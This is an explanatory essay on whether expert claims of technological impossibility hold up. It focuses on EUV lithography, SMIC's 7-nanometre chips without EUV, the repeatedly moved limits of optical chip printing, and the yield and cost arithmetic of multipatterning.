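# How reliable are expert claims that a technology cannot be reached without a specific input?

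## What a claim of impossibility asserts

A necessity claim is a judgment that a developer cannot reach a stated capability without a stated input. The input can be a machine, a material, a secret or a quantity of computing power. Engineers make necessity claims when they plan a product, and governments act on them when they choose which exports to ban. Each claim implies a capability ceiling, the highest level that a forecaster expects a developer to reach without the input.

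One often-repeated claim is that chips of the 7-nanometre generation cannot be made without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In lithography, chipmakers use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and a shorter wavelength prints a finer pattern. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. This makes them a chokepoint, an input with so few suppliers that someone can withhold it, and the Dutch government has withheld them from China since 2019.

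The claim that 7-nanometre chips cannot be made without EUV is false if taken literally. Dick James called the need for EUV at this level a "media (and political) supposition" in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* (2023), written for TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see how their makers built them. Huawei had just launched a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. James pointed out that TSMC of Taiwan and Intel had both made 7-nanometre products without EUV. They used multipatterning, which prints one dense layer of the chip in several steps because a single exposure is too coarse. TSMC's original 7-nanometre process had been in volume production for more than a year when TSMC (2019) announced that its first EUV process was reaching customers in high volume.

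Samsung's engineers had meant something narrower. In 2016 Seong-Sue Kim of Samsung's research centre said in Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* that DUV had advanced technologically, "but the problem is cost", and so "we need EUV". His colleague Hong Hao predicted in Semiconductor Engineering's *To 10nm And Beyond* that a 7-nanometre generation without EUV would be expensive and short-lived. Neither man said that a factory could not make 7-nanometre chips without EUV, and TSMC was then planning to make them that way.

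Others have made the claim only about China. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China’s Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, wrote that the Dutch ban would keep Chinese factories from progressing beyond 7 nanometres "for the foreseeable future", meaning that they could reach 7 nanometres but nothing finer. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, spoke only of delay, estimating in Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* how far the ban would leave China behind the West.

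Whether 7-nanometre chips need EUV depends on what "need" means. Chipmakers can make them without it, but a company that has to earn a profit would probably not go on doing so once EUV machines were ready.

### The parts of a necessity claim

Nobody can test a necessity claim until it specifies who cannot reach the technology, what level counts as reaching it, which input is missing, at what cost and scale, and by what date. Speakers usually leave some of these out, and listeners fill them in with what they already believe.

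The most important part of the claim is who it says is unable, because "nobody can do this without X" and "this country, denied X, cannot do it" need different evidence. One counterexample anywhere in the world disproves a claim about everybody, and TSMC provided one for 7-nanometre chips. TSMC had experience that SMIC lacked, so its success does not disprove a claim about SMIC. But it shows that a workaround (any route to the capability that avoids the supposedly necessary input) exists, so a sceptic now has to argue that SMIC cannot follow it. Analysts quoted in De Chant's *The Chip Choke Point* (2021) did so, saying that SMIC was about four generations behind, that each generation's problems carry over into the next, and that the sensible course was to leave advanced chips alone for the time being.

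The level of technology that a claim rules out can be hard to define. "7-nanometre" names a generation of manufacturing process and does not correspond to any one length on the chip, so a firm can match a rival on one measure and trail on another. *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) reports that SMIC's N+3 process packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, which uses EUV. N+3 does not match the performance or efficiency of modern processes. Whether SMIC has passed Khan and Flynn's ceiling therefore depends partly on how its process is classified. Shilov's headline calls N+3 a third-generation 7-nanometre process, which would mean SMIC has not passed the ceiling, but *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes Chinese DUV production as approaching the 5-nanometre class.

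People who repeat a claim of impossibility also tend to name a smaller missing input than the original claim did. SMIC managed without EUV machines but still relied on ASML. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a think-tank report in favour of tighter export controls, puts ASML's share of shipments of immersion DUV machines (the more advanced kind, with a film of water under the lens) at 90 percent, and China's share of ASML's 2024 sales of them at 70 percent. These machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site in China. Khan and Flynn's strongest claim covered far more than EUV: they judged that China would find it "nearly impossible" to develop or even maintain advanced factories if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all refused it their specialised equipment. The three governments have never withheld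 all of that equipment, so the judgment is untested.

Words like "required" and "essential" obscure cost and scale. The American Enterprise Institute opens its report by calling EUV machines "required to print modern AI chips", but a page later it describes EUV as the best way of printing them, though "not the only way". Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, used "essential" just as loosely in October 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026), he called the machines essential for advanced chips while presenting designs with shorter wiring paths inside the chip, which Huawei intends to use to compensate for not having the machines.

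A claim that something is impossible for "the foreseeable future" has no end date, so it can be proved wrong but never confirmed. Optimists get dates wrong too. According to De Chant, SMIC began saying in March 2020 that it would mass-produce, without EUV, chips equal to TSMC's previous generation by the end of that year. TechInsights did not find a 7-nanometre SMIC chip until 2022, when it identified one made for mining Bitcoin.

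### Four kinds of limit

Necessity claims also differ in what backs them. There are four kinds of limit, and the chip example happens to include all of them:

- A theorem or physical law. An immersion DUV machine cannot print features finer than about 38 nanometres in a single exposure, a figure that Graphien, in *Litho World & Commerce*, takes from the formula linking resolution to wavelength and lens size.
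- Current engineering practice. The consultant Woz Ahmed gave DUV's limit as 7 nanometres in the South China Morning Post's *China’s top chip maker SMIC may have achieved tech breakthrough, experts say*.
- Economics. Samsung wanted EUV at 7 nanometres because going without it cost too much.
- Denied access. Khan and Flynn expected Chinese factories to stall because the Dutch government would not let ASML sell them the machine.

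Physical laws hold, but they usually cover less than people suppose. The 38-nanometre limit still stands for a single exposure, but many people drew a false conclusion from it because multipatterning uses several. People can also mistake a judgement about engineering for a physical law. Ahmed introduced his limit with the words "in theory", yet a year later James expected multipatterning to get SMIC to 5 nanometres and potentially to 3, with lower yields and higher costs. The physics had not changed in that year. Both men were judging how far engineers could push a known technique, and informed people can disagree about that.

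An economic limit constrains only producers that have to cover their costs. ASML, which sells both DUV and EUV machines and charges more for EUV, counted 34 lithography steps for a 7-nanometre chip made with DUV alone and 9 with EUV alone. A firm with shareholders will give that difference serious weight. But Khan and Flynn calculated that state subsidies came to more than 40 percent of SMIC's revenue between 2014 and 2018, against roughly 1 to 3 percent at Intel, TSMC and Samsung. They presented the figure as a sign of weakness, and it may well show that SMIC is inefficient. It also means that an argument from profit, though sound for Samsung, is much less useful for predicting what SMIC will do.

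A claim that denied access will block a technology depends on the other kinds of claim. Withholding a machine doesn't stop anyone who can do the job as well without it, so a prediction that an export ban will work is no more reliable than the engineering or economic judgment behind it. The prediction also depends on governments keeping the ban in force and closing the routes around it.

### Existence, cost and volume

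A claim that a party "cannot" make a technology may mean that the party cannot make it at all, cannot make it at a competitive cost, or cannot make it in large numbers. These meanings correspond to an existence test, a cost test and a volume test, and the same technology can pass one and fail another.

China's attempts to build its own lithography machines are a simple case. Luke James reported in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (August 2026) that China had an EUV prototype that had produced no chips, and that it made five lithography machines a year against ASML's 130. The EUV prototype exists, but the ability to make chips with it does not yet. China does build DUV machines, but ASML's output is 26 times as large. Samirul Ariff Othman, an analyst quoted in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026), said the question about the DUV machines was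 moving on from "can China build one?" to whether it could make them reliably and with competitive yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work).

The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20 percent. It puts China's present output at 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the American-led chip industry. The institute's argument depends on the EUV ban having worked and the DUV route being dangerous, so both the small present share and the large forecasts in the same report deserve some caution. It also estimates that Chinese firms could start several million 7-nanometre-class wafers on the machines they bought in 2024, which it calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis.

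People in the industry who still defend the original claim now mostly defend it on cost. Sohail (2026) reported in July, in *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China's Commercial Chip Rise*, that the chief executive of Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, does not believe multipatterning with low yields can keep China competitive in the long term. He has a commercial interest in EUV, but the experts Stokel-Walker cites in October similarly think that further steps with DUV are possible but unlikely to be profitable.

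Which test matters depends on the use. A weapons programme that needs a few thousand processors could accept a yield of 20 percent. A company that wants to sell computing power to the public at world prices has to pass all three tests.

### Four outcomes

A claim that a technology requires a specific input can turn out to have held, to have been broken late, to have been broken at a penalty, or to have been false when it was made.

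A claim has held if nobody it covers has reached the level without the input by its date. The single-exposure limit of DUV has held. If a claim rests on anything weaker than a physical law, we can say only that it has held so far.

A claim is broken late if someone reaches the level without the input, but well after those who had it. The Kirin 9030 Pro, a Huawei processor made by SMIC, was the most advanced chip made in China when it came out in late 2025. Lee quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as comparing its performance to a three-year-old flagship Android phone's.

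A claim is broken at a penalty if the level is reached at a higher cost, a lower yield or a smaller volume. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), another Washington think tank, gave this verdict on the EUV ban. It called the ban remarkably successful but complained that Chinese chips had come uncomfortably close to the cutting edge, through a process that cuts yields and raises costs. Claims are often broken both late and at a penalty, as at SMIC, and a fair score records both.

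A claim that something is impossible is false when made if someone has already done it. Graphien, a pseudonymous lithographer with decades in the industry, traces the 2019 ban to the US Commerce Department's assumption that only EUV could enable 7 nanometres "at production scale". At the time, TSMC was already selling 7-nanometre chips made at that scale with DUV.

In this last case, much of the error seems to have come in when officials and journalists repeated an engineering judgment without its conditions. When TechInsights published its discovery in 2022, Clarke remarked in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that the news dismayed lay readers but that informed people in the industry had fully expected it. De Chant's experts had also been careful. In 2021 Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that it was "really hard to get commercial yields", not that SMIC would fail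 to make such chips. TechInsights' *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*, a set of answers to readers' questions about the 2022 chip, treats the feat as feasible and SMIC's capacity as probably very limited. Some experts, however, including Ahmed, did put the limit too low.

### Why forecasters rely on ceilings

Someone forecasting a country's or company's technology has to spread probability over a wide range of outcomes, most of which they know little about. A claim that the technology cannot pass a certain level is attractive because it rules out every outcome above that level. It also looks like the firmest part of the forecast, because it comes from specialists and appears to rest on physics.

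A wrong ceiling is correspondingly damaging. If a forecaster overestimates a rival's costs by a fifth, the forecast is off by about that much, and new data will correct it. But if they accept a ceiling as fact, they assign zero probability to every outcome above it, and under Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence), no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The error also spreads to other estimates, because a ceiling on chips implies a ceiling on computing power, and then on the AI systems a country can train. This is how the expected effects of chip export controls came to depend on judgments about lithography.

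Khan and Flynn's work shows how much a forecast can depend on one such assumption. They forecast that export controls on equipment would cut China's share of world chip-making capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, or from 3 to 0.2 percent when capacity was weighted by how advanced the chips were. In their view, the fall to 0.2 percent would end China's hope of competing in advanced chips for the foreseeable future. That figure assumes that China loses all its factories for chips of 45 nanometres and below because the imported machines wear out and nobody replaces them. Khan and Flynn stated this condition openly, but it was never met, because ASML went on selling DUV machines to Chinese buyers. Anyone who used the 0.2 percent figure in their own forecast without the condition would have left out the production that followed.

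## How the end of optical chip printing was calculated, and why it kept moving

Predictions that chipmakers would soon have to give up ordinary light are much older than the dispute over EUV. Herriott (1983), in *The Development of Device Lithography*, recalled that engineers had assumed since the early 1970s that optical machines were at their limit and would be replaced within a few years. They expected the replacement to use X-rays or electron beams, which have far shorter wavelengths than visible or ultraviolet light.

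These forecasters used a correct formula but calculated the wrong limit because they treated the values of their day as fixed.

### The formula and the numbers put into it

An optical lithography machine projects the image of a mask, a template of the circuit, onto a wafer coated with resist, a chemical that light alters. The Rayleigh criterion gives the size of the finest detail it can print:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

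A smaller result is better. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can take in. The factor k1 covers nearly everything else, including resist chemistry and how tightly the factory controls its process.

A fine image is useless if the wafer lies outside the range of heights at which it is sharp. That range is the depth of focus:

depth of focus = k2 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

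Here k2 is a constant of about 0.5. Because the aperture is squared, a wider lens costs focus faster than it gains resolution.

Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed how the industry used these formulas. She interviewed more than a hundred people, going through the history of the machines project by project, and collected costs and sales for every commercial development project from 1962 to 1986. In 1977, when experts first confidently predicted the end of optical lithography, they took k1 to be about 1.0 and believed apertures could not go much above 0.167. Machines of the time used 436-nanometre light, so the finest feature they could print was 1.0 × 436 / 0.167, or about 2,600 nanometres (2.6 micrometres). The experts thought wavelengths below about 240 nanometres would be difficult to use. Replacing 436 with 240 gives 1.44 micrometres, which became the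 predicted limit of optical lithography.

Henderson mistakenly calls the 240-nanometre light the "i-line". The i-line of a mercury lamp is at 365 nanometres, according to both *Marching of the microlithography horses*, a history Lin wrote at TSMC in 2007, and Ronse's *Optical lithography* (2006). At 365 nanometres the same calculation gives a limit of 2.2 micrometres, so the limit of 1.44 micrometres already allowed for a move into the deep ultraviolet. Her argument still holds, because both limits turned out to be far too high.

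The experts had a reason for ruling out bigger lenses. Chipmakers in the early 1980s wanted a depth of focus about three times the resolution. Dividing the second formula by the first gives

depth of focus / resolution = (k2 / k1) / numerical aperture

and the wavelength cancels out. With k2 at 0.5 and k1 at 1.0, the ratio falls below three as soon as the aperture exceeds about 0.167. A shorter wavelength, on the other hand, improves resolution and leaves the ratio alone. Anyone who accepted the three-to-one rule would therefore conclude that wavelength was the only way forward, and that light would run out of usable wavelengths at 1.44 micrometres.

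### How the premises failed

The aperture of 0.167 belonged to the scanning projection aligner, the machine most factories used from 1974 to 1980. It forms the image with curved mirrors, and engineers found its aperture very hard to widen. Steppers, which expose the wafer one small field at a time, could use glass lenses with much wider apertures. Henderson dates the first steppers to 1978 and their general acceptance to 1980. Lin puts them earlier, with a Canon machine of aperture 0.31 in 1975. If he is right, that machine had passed the lens limit two years before experts relied on it. In the early 1980s Nikon and Canon, which both had long experience in optics, entered the business and improved lens design in ways that Western rivals took some years to match. Henderson estimates that larger lenses alone lowered the limit to about 0.9 micrometres, even with the old 436-nanometre light.

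The focus rule failed next. Chipmakers put more and more effort into keeping wafers in focus, and by 1994 the leading ones could work with a ratio of about one to one, which allows an aperture of 0.5. According to Lin, chemical-mechanical polishing, which flattens the wafer between layers, later helped too. It cut the depth of focus a factory needed from 650 nanometres to less than 200. Even a forecaster who was an expert on lenses could have missed this, because the improvement came from wafer polishing.

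By the early 1990s, better resists and process control had lowered k1 to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. In 1980 Marc Levenson and colleagues at IBM had proposed a way to lower it further with phase-shifted masks, which make stray light from neighbouring openings cancel out. According to Physics Today's *Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X-Ray Lithography*, the idea received little attention until around 1991, when two Japanese firms used it to make simple devices with features of 0.17 to 0.18 micrometres.

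The wavelength premise came closest to being right. Factories got below 240 nanometres, but only to 193. Rothschild's *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography* (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2010) describes how the industry worked on 157-nanometre light from 1997 to 2003, then gave it up because of problems with materials and the economics of growing the lens crystals. Chipmakers instead put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the aperture to 1.35, above the maximum of 1 possible in air. Engineers had considered this technique impractical a few years before.

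The table compares the values Henderson gives for the late 1970s with those Rothschild gives for 2010. The last column and the bottom row follow from the formula.

| | Late 1970s | 2010 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 436 nm | 193 nm | 2.3 times |
| Numerical aperture | 0.167 | 1.35 | 8.1 times |
| k1 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 3.7 times |
| Resolution | 2,600 nm | 39 nm | 68 times |

Shortening the wavelength, the only route the forecasters thought open, contributed least. Ronse, who worked at the Belgian research centre IMEC, explains that a manufacturer would leave it until last because it requires the most changes. Lowering k1 lets a factory keep its machine. A larger aperture requires a new machine, but the factory can keep its resist and light source. A new wavelength usually requires a new resist, light source and lens materials, and takes five to ten years to mature. At 248 nanometres,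 for example, the established resists absorbed too much light, and traces of ammonia in factory air spoiled their replacement until engineers installed filters.

### What the experts took for granted

Henderson attributes the error to tacit knowledge, which people use without stating or examining it. After years of refining one type of machine for one type of customer, engineers came to treat the customer's focus requirement and the quality of the resist as part of the physics, and so mistook "levels of current performance" for absolute limits. Her best example is the value of k1, which appears in the formula as a plain number but summed up a great deal of poorly understood experience in particular factories.

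The profession's publications support her. In 1983 the journal *Optical Engineering* published a special issue on printing features smaller than a micrometre, with articles on electron beams, X-rays and ion beams but none on optical machines. Kirk (1987) pointed out in *Optical Microlithography* that within four years engineers had printed half-micrometre features with light.

Herriott's record is similar. In 1975 he wrote that diffraction generally limited optical methods to lines wider than 5 micrometres in practical production. Lin thinks he meant machines that hold the mask just above the wafer with no lens in between. By 1983 Herriott was working for Perkin-Elmer, a maker of optical machines, and describing steppers that printed 1-micrometre features. He had also concluded that the debate had wrongly focused on resolution, when factories had actually been held back by the difficulty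 of lining up each layer with the one below and keeping line widths even.

Lin is just as frank about his own predictions. In 1987, when factories were printing at 0.75 micrometres, he wrote that 0.18 was "not impossible". He considered this very aggressive at the time, but it was too pessimistic because he hadn't foreseen polishing. He then moved his limit to 0.13 micrometres, and again underestimated what lenses and focus control would allow. By 2007 his limit was 19 nanometres. Lin knew the subject as well as anyone and was optimistic by the standards of his field, but he still missed improvements from outside his own part of it.

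Henderson also warns about forecasts that appear to succeed. If X-rays had taken over on schedule, historians could have explained the end of optical lithography as a simple consequence of the Rayleigh criterion, and nobody would have discovered that lenses and resists could still be improved so much. Forecasts also guide investment, so a predicted limit can come true because companies stop spending on the technology. Henderson studied only one technology, which is interesting because it lasted unexpectedly long, so her evidence shows how a calculated limit can be wrong but gives little indication of how often that happens.

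### The money bet on X-rays

Companies and governments spent heavily because of these forecasts. According to Henderson, IBM had invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography by 1994. Physics Today reported in 1991 that IBM had spent about $100 million on a single X-ray facility at East Fishkill, New York, and that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA was spending $32.5 million on a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory. In Japan, a consortium of 13 companies had a budget of $100 million, including $70 million from the government.

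The X-rays came from an electron storage ring, in which magnets bend the path of fast electrons, making them radiate. No lens could focus X-rays with a wavelength of about 1 nanometre, so engineers placed the mask a few hundredths of a millimetre above the wafer and printed its shadow. The pattern on the mask therefore had to be as small as the pattern on the chip, whereas the pattern on an optical mask could be five times larger. The X-ray pattern also had to sit on a membrane only a few micrometres thick, and a speck of dirt taller than the gap between mask and wafer could damage the membrane.

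IBM's engineers made X-ray lithography work, but it was still far from meeting the demands of cost and volume. Lesoine and Leavey (1998), in *IBM advanced lithography facility*, reported that the ring was available about 99 percent of the time and that test memory circuits with 175-nanometre features worked about as well as those printed optically alongside them. They called X-rays the "most likely successor" to optical lithography, though they ran the facility and were looking for partners, so they had reason to be enthusiastic. Their first machines exposed at most four wafers an hour, while optical machines of the time exposed 30 to 50.

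Optical printing also kept improving. Engineers designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, which would have beaten the optical machines of the late 1970s. By 1994, Henderson reports, an X-ray machine had to reach about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying. The forecasters had in effect compared future X-ray machines with existing optical ones. Pease (2005), in *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it*, concluded that a newcomer has to be ten times better than an established technology to displace it.

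### Limits announced later

Each time optical machines passed a limit, experts calculated a new one. When Henderson wrote in 1994, experts put the limit at around 0.2 micrometres and expected that, at the current rate of progress, optical machines would no longer be used for the most advanced work within three or four years. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, saw no way for conventional optics to go below 0.18 micrometres. He remembered that "some of us said this about the one micron level", but thought that this time there were fundamental problems with materials. By 2002 the most advanced chips had lines 0.13 micrometres wide, according to the president of a lens maker quoted in *Lithography takes a leap forward*. Moore had identified a real obstacle but expected it too early. Problems with materials did stop the industry when it tried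 to use light with a wavelength of 157 nanometres, but by then its engineers had found other ways to print finer lines.

According to Rothschild, a leading expert wrote in early 2002 that optical lithography would need replacing at the 45-nanometre generation unless an invention significantly changed the practice. By 2010 chipmakers were making that generation optically. The invention was water immersion, so the expert's conditional statement was correct.

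Forecast dates for the successors were no more reliable. In 2003 the industry expected to adopt 157-nanometre light in 2007 and EUV in 2009. By 2005, according to SemiWiki, both dates had slipped by two years. *FAB Expectations*, published in 2008 by the optics society SPIE, records a joke among lithographers that the death of optical lithography is "always seven years away". Flagello, who worked for Nikon's American research company, wrote in the conference abstract *Forecasting Optical Lithography* that "nobody predicted" the progress of 193-nanometre machines.

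### The limit that holds

The Rayleigh criterion contains a real limit, because k1 cannot go below 0.25 for a regular pattern of lines printed in one exposure, with resolution defined as half the pitch (the distance from one line to the next).

The lower limit on k1 follows from how a lens forms an image. A mask with regular lines splits the light into several beams, and the finer the lines, the wider the angle between beams. The lens must catch at least two of them, since a single beam carries no information about the pattern. If the light strikes the mask straight on, the lens has to catch a beam deflected by an angle whose sine is the wavelength divided by the pitch, which gives a k1 of 0.5 in Ronse's version of the formula. Engineers can tilt the light so that one beam enters at one edge of the lens and its neighbour at the opposite edge. This doubles the usable angle and halves the finest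 pitch, so k1 falls to 0.25, the lowest value possible with one exposure.

For 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35, the limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. Real machines don't quite reach it, so the usual figure for a single exposure is 37 or 38 nanometres.

The same reasoning would have produced a sound physical limit in 1977. A lens in air cannot have a numerical aperture greater than 1. With k1 at 0.25 and the 240-nanometre light that experts already thought usable, the formula gives 60 nanometres, 24 times finer than the limit they announced. Nobody could have built such a lens then, and 60 nanometres would have been a useless forecast for 1985. But planners could have used it to see how much of the announced limit came from physics and how much from the state of the art.

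### What the forecasters got right

A much shorter wavelength did eventually enter production. In 1991 Physics Today described experiments at Bell Labs that used mirrors to project an image with X-rays of about 13 nanometres, which the industry now calls EUV, and reported that the Bell group considered commercial use far from certain. In 2005 Pease still classed EUV as a form of X-ray lithography. He called its pursuit "irrational" and saw no prospect of anything displacing optical lithography in mainstream chipmaking within ten years. That forecast was correct. According to SemiWiki, IBM's Lars Liebmann, who had worked on X-rays for years, later remarked that EUV was less advanced than X-ray lithography had been when its developers found that it would not work. EUV nevertheless reached high-volume production at TSMC in 2019.

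That was about three decades after the date implied by the first forecasts, and much later than EUV's developers had hoped. According to *The Fab visualizations*, an unsigned online history, most of the engineers who watched an early American prototype run believed they were within five years of a production machine, but it took eighteen.

Cost was a major reason chipmakers adopted EUV, as Samsung's engineers had expected. AnandTech's *EUV Lithography Makes Good Progress, Still Not Ready for Prime Time*, from 2016, reported that TSMC could use one EUV exposure to print a pattern that took four masks on a 193-nanometre machine. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EUV is so difficult*, the lithographer Chris Mack said that "anything is possible" with the older light, and that the question was whether it could be done at a worthwhile cost. When Moore gave his mistaken limit in 1995, he also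 warned that a production tool that cost about $12,000 in 1968 would soon cost $12 million, and that finance would come to control the pace of progress.

Lithographers are now discussing the end of EUV in similar terms. *Are there no more wavelengths?* (Hutcheson, March 2026) reported that people at the field's main conference were asking whether EUV was the last wavelength. Others are trying X-rays again, including Inversion Semiconductor, an American start-up that wants to challenge ASML with light from a particle accelerator (Li, August 2026, *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography*). The company says it is still several years from building a test machine (凤凰网, 2026, *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML*).

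## Printing finer circuits without extreme ultraviolet light

Chipmakers overcome the single-exposure limit by multipatterning, and every company that has made 7-nanometre chips without EUV has used it. SMIC's limit therefore depends on how fine a pattern multipatterning can print and how much each extra step costs.

### How multipatterning works

Lithographers describe dense wiring by its pitch, which is twice the resolution the Rayleigh criterion gives. For 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35, that resolution is 35.7 nanometres, so the finest pitch one exposure can print is about 71 nanometres. In practice, machines reach about 76.

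The simplest way round this limit is to expose and etch twice. Engineers cover the wafer with a hard film and a layer of resist, print every second line of the pattern, and etch those lines into the film. Then they replace the resist, print the missing lines halfway between the others, and etch again. A final etch transfers both sets of lines from the film into the chip. Neither exposure prints a pitch below 71 nanometres, but the finished lines have a pitch of about 36 nanometres.

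Alignment is the weak point, because the second set of lines has to land exactly between the lines of the first. At a pitch of 38 nanometres, with lines and gaps of equal width, each gap is 19 nanometres wide. Luke James gives the alignment error of ASML's best immersion machines as 2.5 nanometres. An error of that size makes one gap 13 percent too narrow and its neighbour 13 percent too wide.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids the second exposure. Engineers print one set of lines in a sacrificial material and cover them with a thin, even film. They etch straight down, which leaves the film only on the sides of the lines, and then dissolve the lines. Two thin walls of film remain for each line, and these walls become the pattern. The film's thickness sets the width of the walls, and factories can control that thickness much better than the position of a second exposure.

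For quadruple patterning, engineers use those walls as the next set of sacrificial lines and repeat the process. Each printed line yields four, and the pitch falls to about 18 nanometres in theory. The lithography blogger chentfred gives a practical figure of 19 nanometres in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, a quarter of the 76-nanometre pitch that a real machine can print. The extra lines come from depositing films, so the limit on a single exposure still applies.

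The method needs extra exposures, however, because the film wraps all the way round each sacrificial line and leaves closed loops. These have to be cut into separate wires that start and stop where the circuit needs them. In a patent application that SMIC filed in October 2024, which chentfred analyses, a quadruple-patterned layer can take five masks, one for the starting lines and up to four to cut and block them. Designers also lose freedom, because the lines come out in regular groups. SMIC's engineers propose to use quadruple patterning in some zones of the chip and to expose and etch twice in others, reusing the same masks so that the second kind of zone needs no extra exposures. They aim for a pitch of 24 nanometres, far finer than anything SMIC sells. A patent application is weak evidence of what a factory can do, but this one suggests that SMIC's engineers do not think they have reached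 the technique's limit.

### What the extra steps cost

Each added step can ruin some of the chips. Suppose that multipatterning adds 20 steps and that 99.5 percent of chips survive each one. About 90 percent would then survive all 20 (0.995 to the 20th power). If only 99 percent survive each step, the share falls to 82 percent, and at 98 percent it falls to 67 percent. These figures are hypothetical because chipmakers keep the real ones secret, but they show how much the final share depends on the quality of each step.

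Extra processing and lost chips have a multiplied effect on the cost of each good chip. If the 20 steps raise the cost of a wafer by a fifth and ruin a tenth of the chips, each good chip costs 1.2 / 0.9, or about 1.33, times as much.

The American Enterprise Institute's figure of a 20 percent yield for SMIC's 5-nanometre process is much lower than this arithmetic suggests. If 20 extra steps were the only cause, each would have to ruin nearly 8 percent of the remaining good chips. The low yield more likely comes from an immature process, which factories normally improve with practice. A forecaster who treats an early yield as permanent repeats the mistake of the lithographers who treated the 1977 value of k1 as a constant.

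Defects ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. If defects fall on the wafer at random, a chip with four times the area will have four times as many on average. A process that yields 70 percent working chips at the size of a phone processor would then yield 0.7 to the fourth power, or 24 percent, at four times that size. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued on these grounds that SMIC's newest process suits phones but will not be viable for data-centre chips. Designers can recover some of the loss by building in spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones.

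Multipatterning also takes more machine time. ASML's best immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour, according to Luke James. If a layer needs five masks, the machine must expose each wafer five times, so it completes that layer on at most 66 wafers an hour. A factory that cannot buy more machines therefore has to make fewer chips.

### The ban and the first Chinese 7-nanometre chips

No EUV machine has entered China since the Dutch ban of 2019, which the United States had pushed for, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in June 2026. The United States added much wider controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Dick James describes the sanctions as an attempt to hold Chinese factories at the 14-nanometre generation or coarser.

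SMIC had already passed that level. Its first 7-nanometre chip, the Bitcoin miner, was on sale before the October rules came out. In 2023, SMIC used a second version of the process, called N+2, to make the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. Radio Free Asia (2023) reported that the technology "was meant to be out-of-reach for Chinese chipmakers for years", and that ten members of Congress wanted an explanation.

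The trade press was calmer. Van Gerven wrote in *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale* that nobody should be surprised. TSMC and Intel had already made comparable chips with multipatterning. Intel did so in the generation it first called 10-nanometre and later renamed Intel 7.

American officials' claims then shifted from whether China could make such chips at all to how many it could make and at what cost. On 19 September 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told a House committee that her department had no evidence that the Chinese could make 7-nanometre chips "at scale", according to Toh's *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones*. A few months later Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, testified that SMIC's process was "low-yield", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker SMIC ‘potentially’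 broke US law*.

SMIC's volume grew soon afterwards. By October 2024, SMIC had processed tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's AI processors, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024). They had heard that yields were poor, and judged that the factories would lose money without subsidies, but that these subsidies were tiny compared with what China has spent on industries such as solar panels and electric cars.

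SMIC did all this with imported machines. China bought about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, by the AI Futures Project's count. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC factories connected by an overhead track that can carry wafers. American rules barred one factory from importing advanced tools but let the other import them to make older kinds of chip. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, Chinese firms were "aggressively acquiring" advanced DUV machines that the rules denied only to certain companies.

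Patel and colleagues argued that because SMIC still relied on imported machines, Washington could do far more damage by blocking all equipment with any American content, along with its servicing. They expected this to leave Chinese factories badly handicapped "if not inoperable within six months". No government has tried this. The MATCH Act, a bill that Congress took up in April 2026, would come closer by banning the servicing of machines already in China. Luke James reports that Chinese factories have been preparing for it with independent engineers and grey-market parts.

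### What the N+3 teardown found

N+3, the third version of SMIC's process, appeared in late 2025 in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. The most detailed public measurements come from Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a SemiAnalysis report from June. They photographed thin slices of the chip under an electron microscope, and did the same with a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, a later version of its 7-nanometre process.

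The pitches they measured show where SMIC needed each technique.

| Technique | Finest pitch in theory | Finest pitch in practice | N+3 layers that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exposure | 71 nm | 76 nm | Upper wiring, 80 nm and wider |
| Double patterning | 36 nm | 38 nm | Second, third and fourth wiring layers, at 38, 40 and 44 nm |
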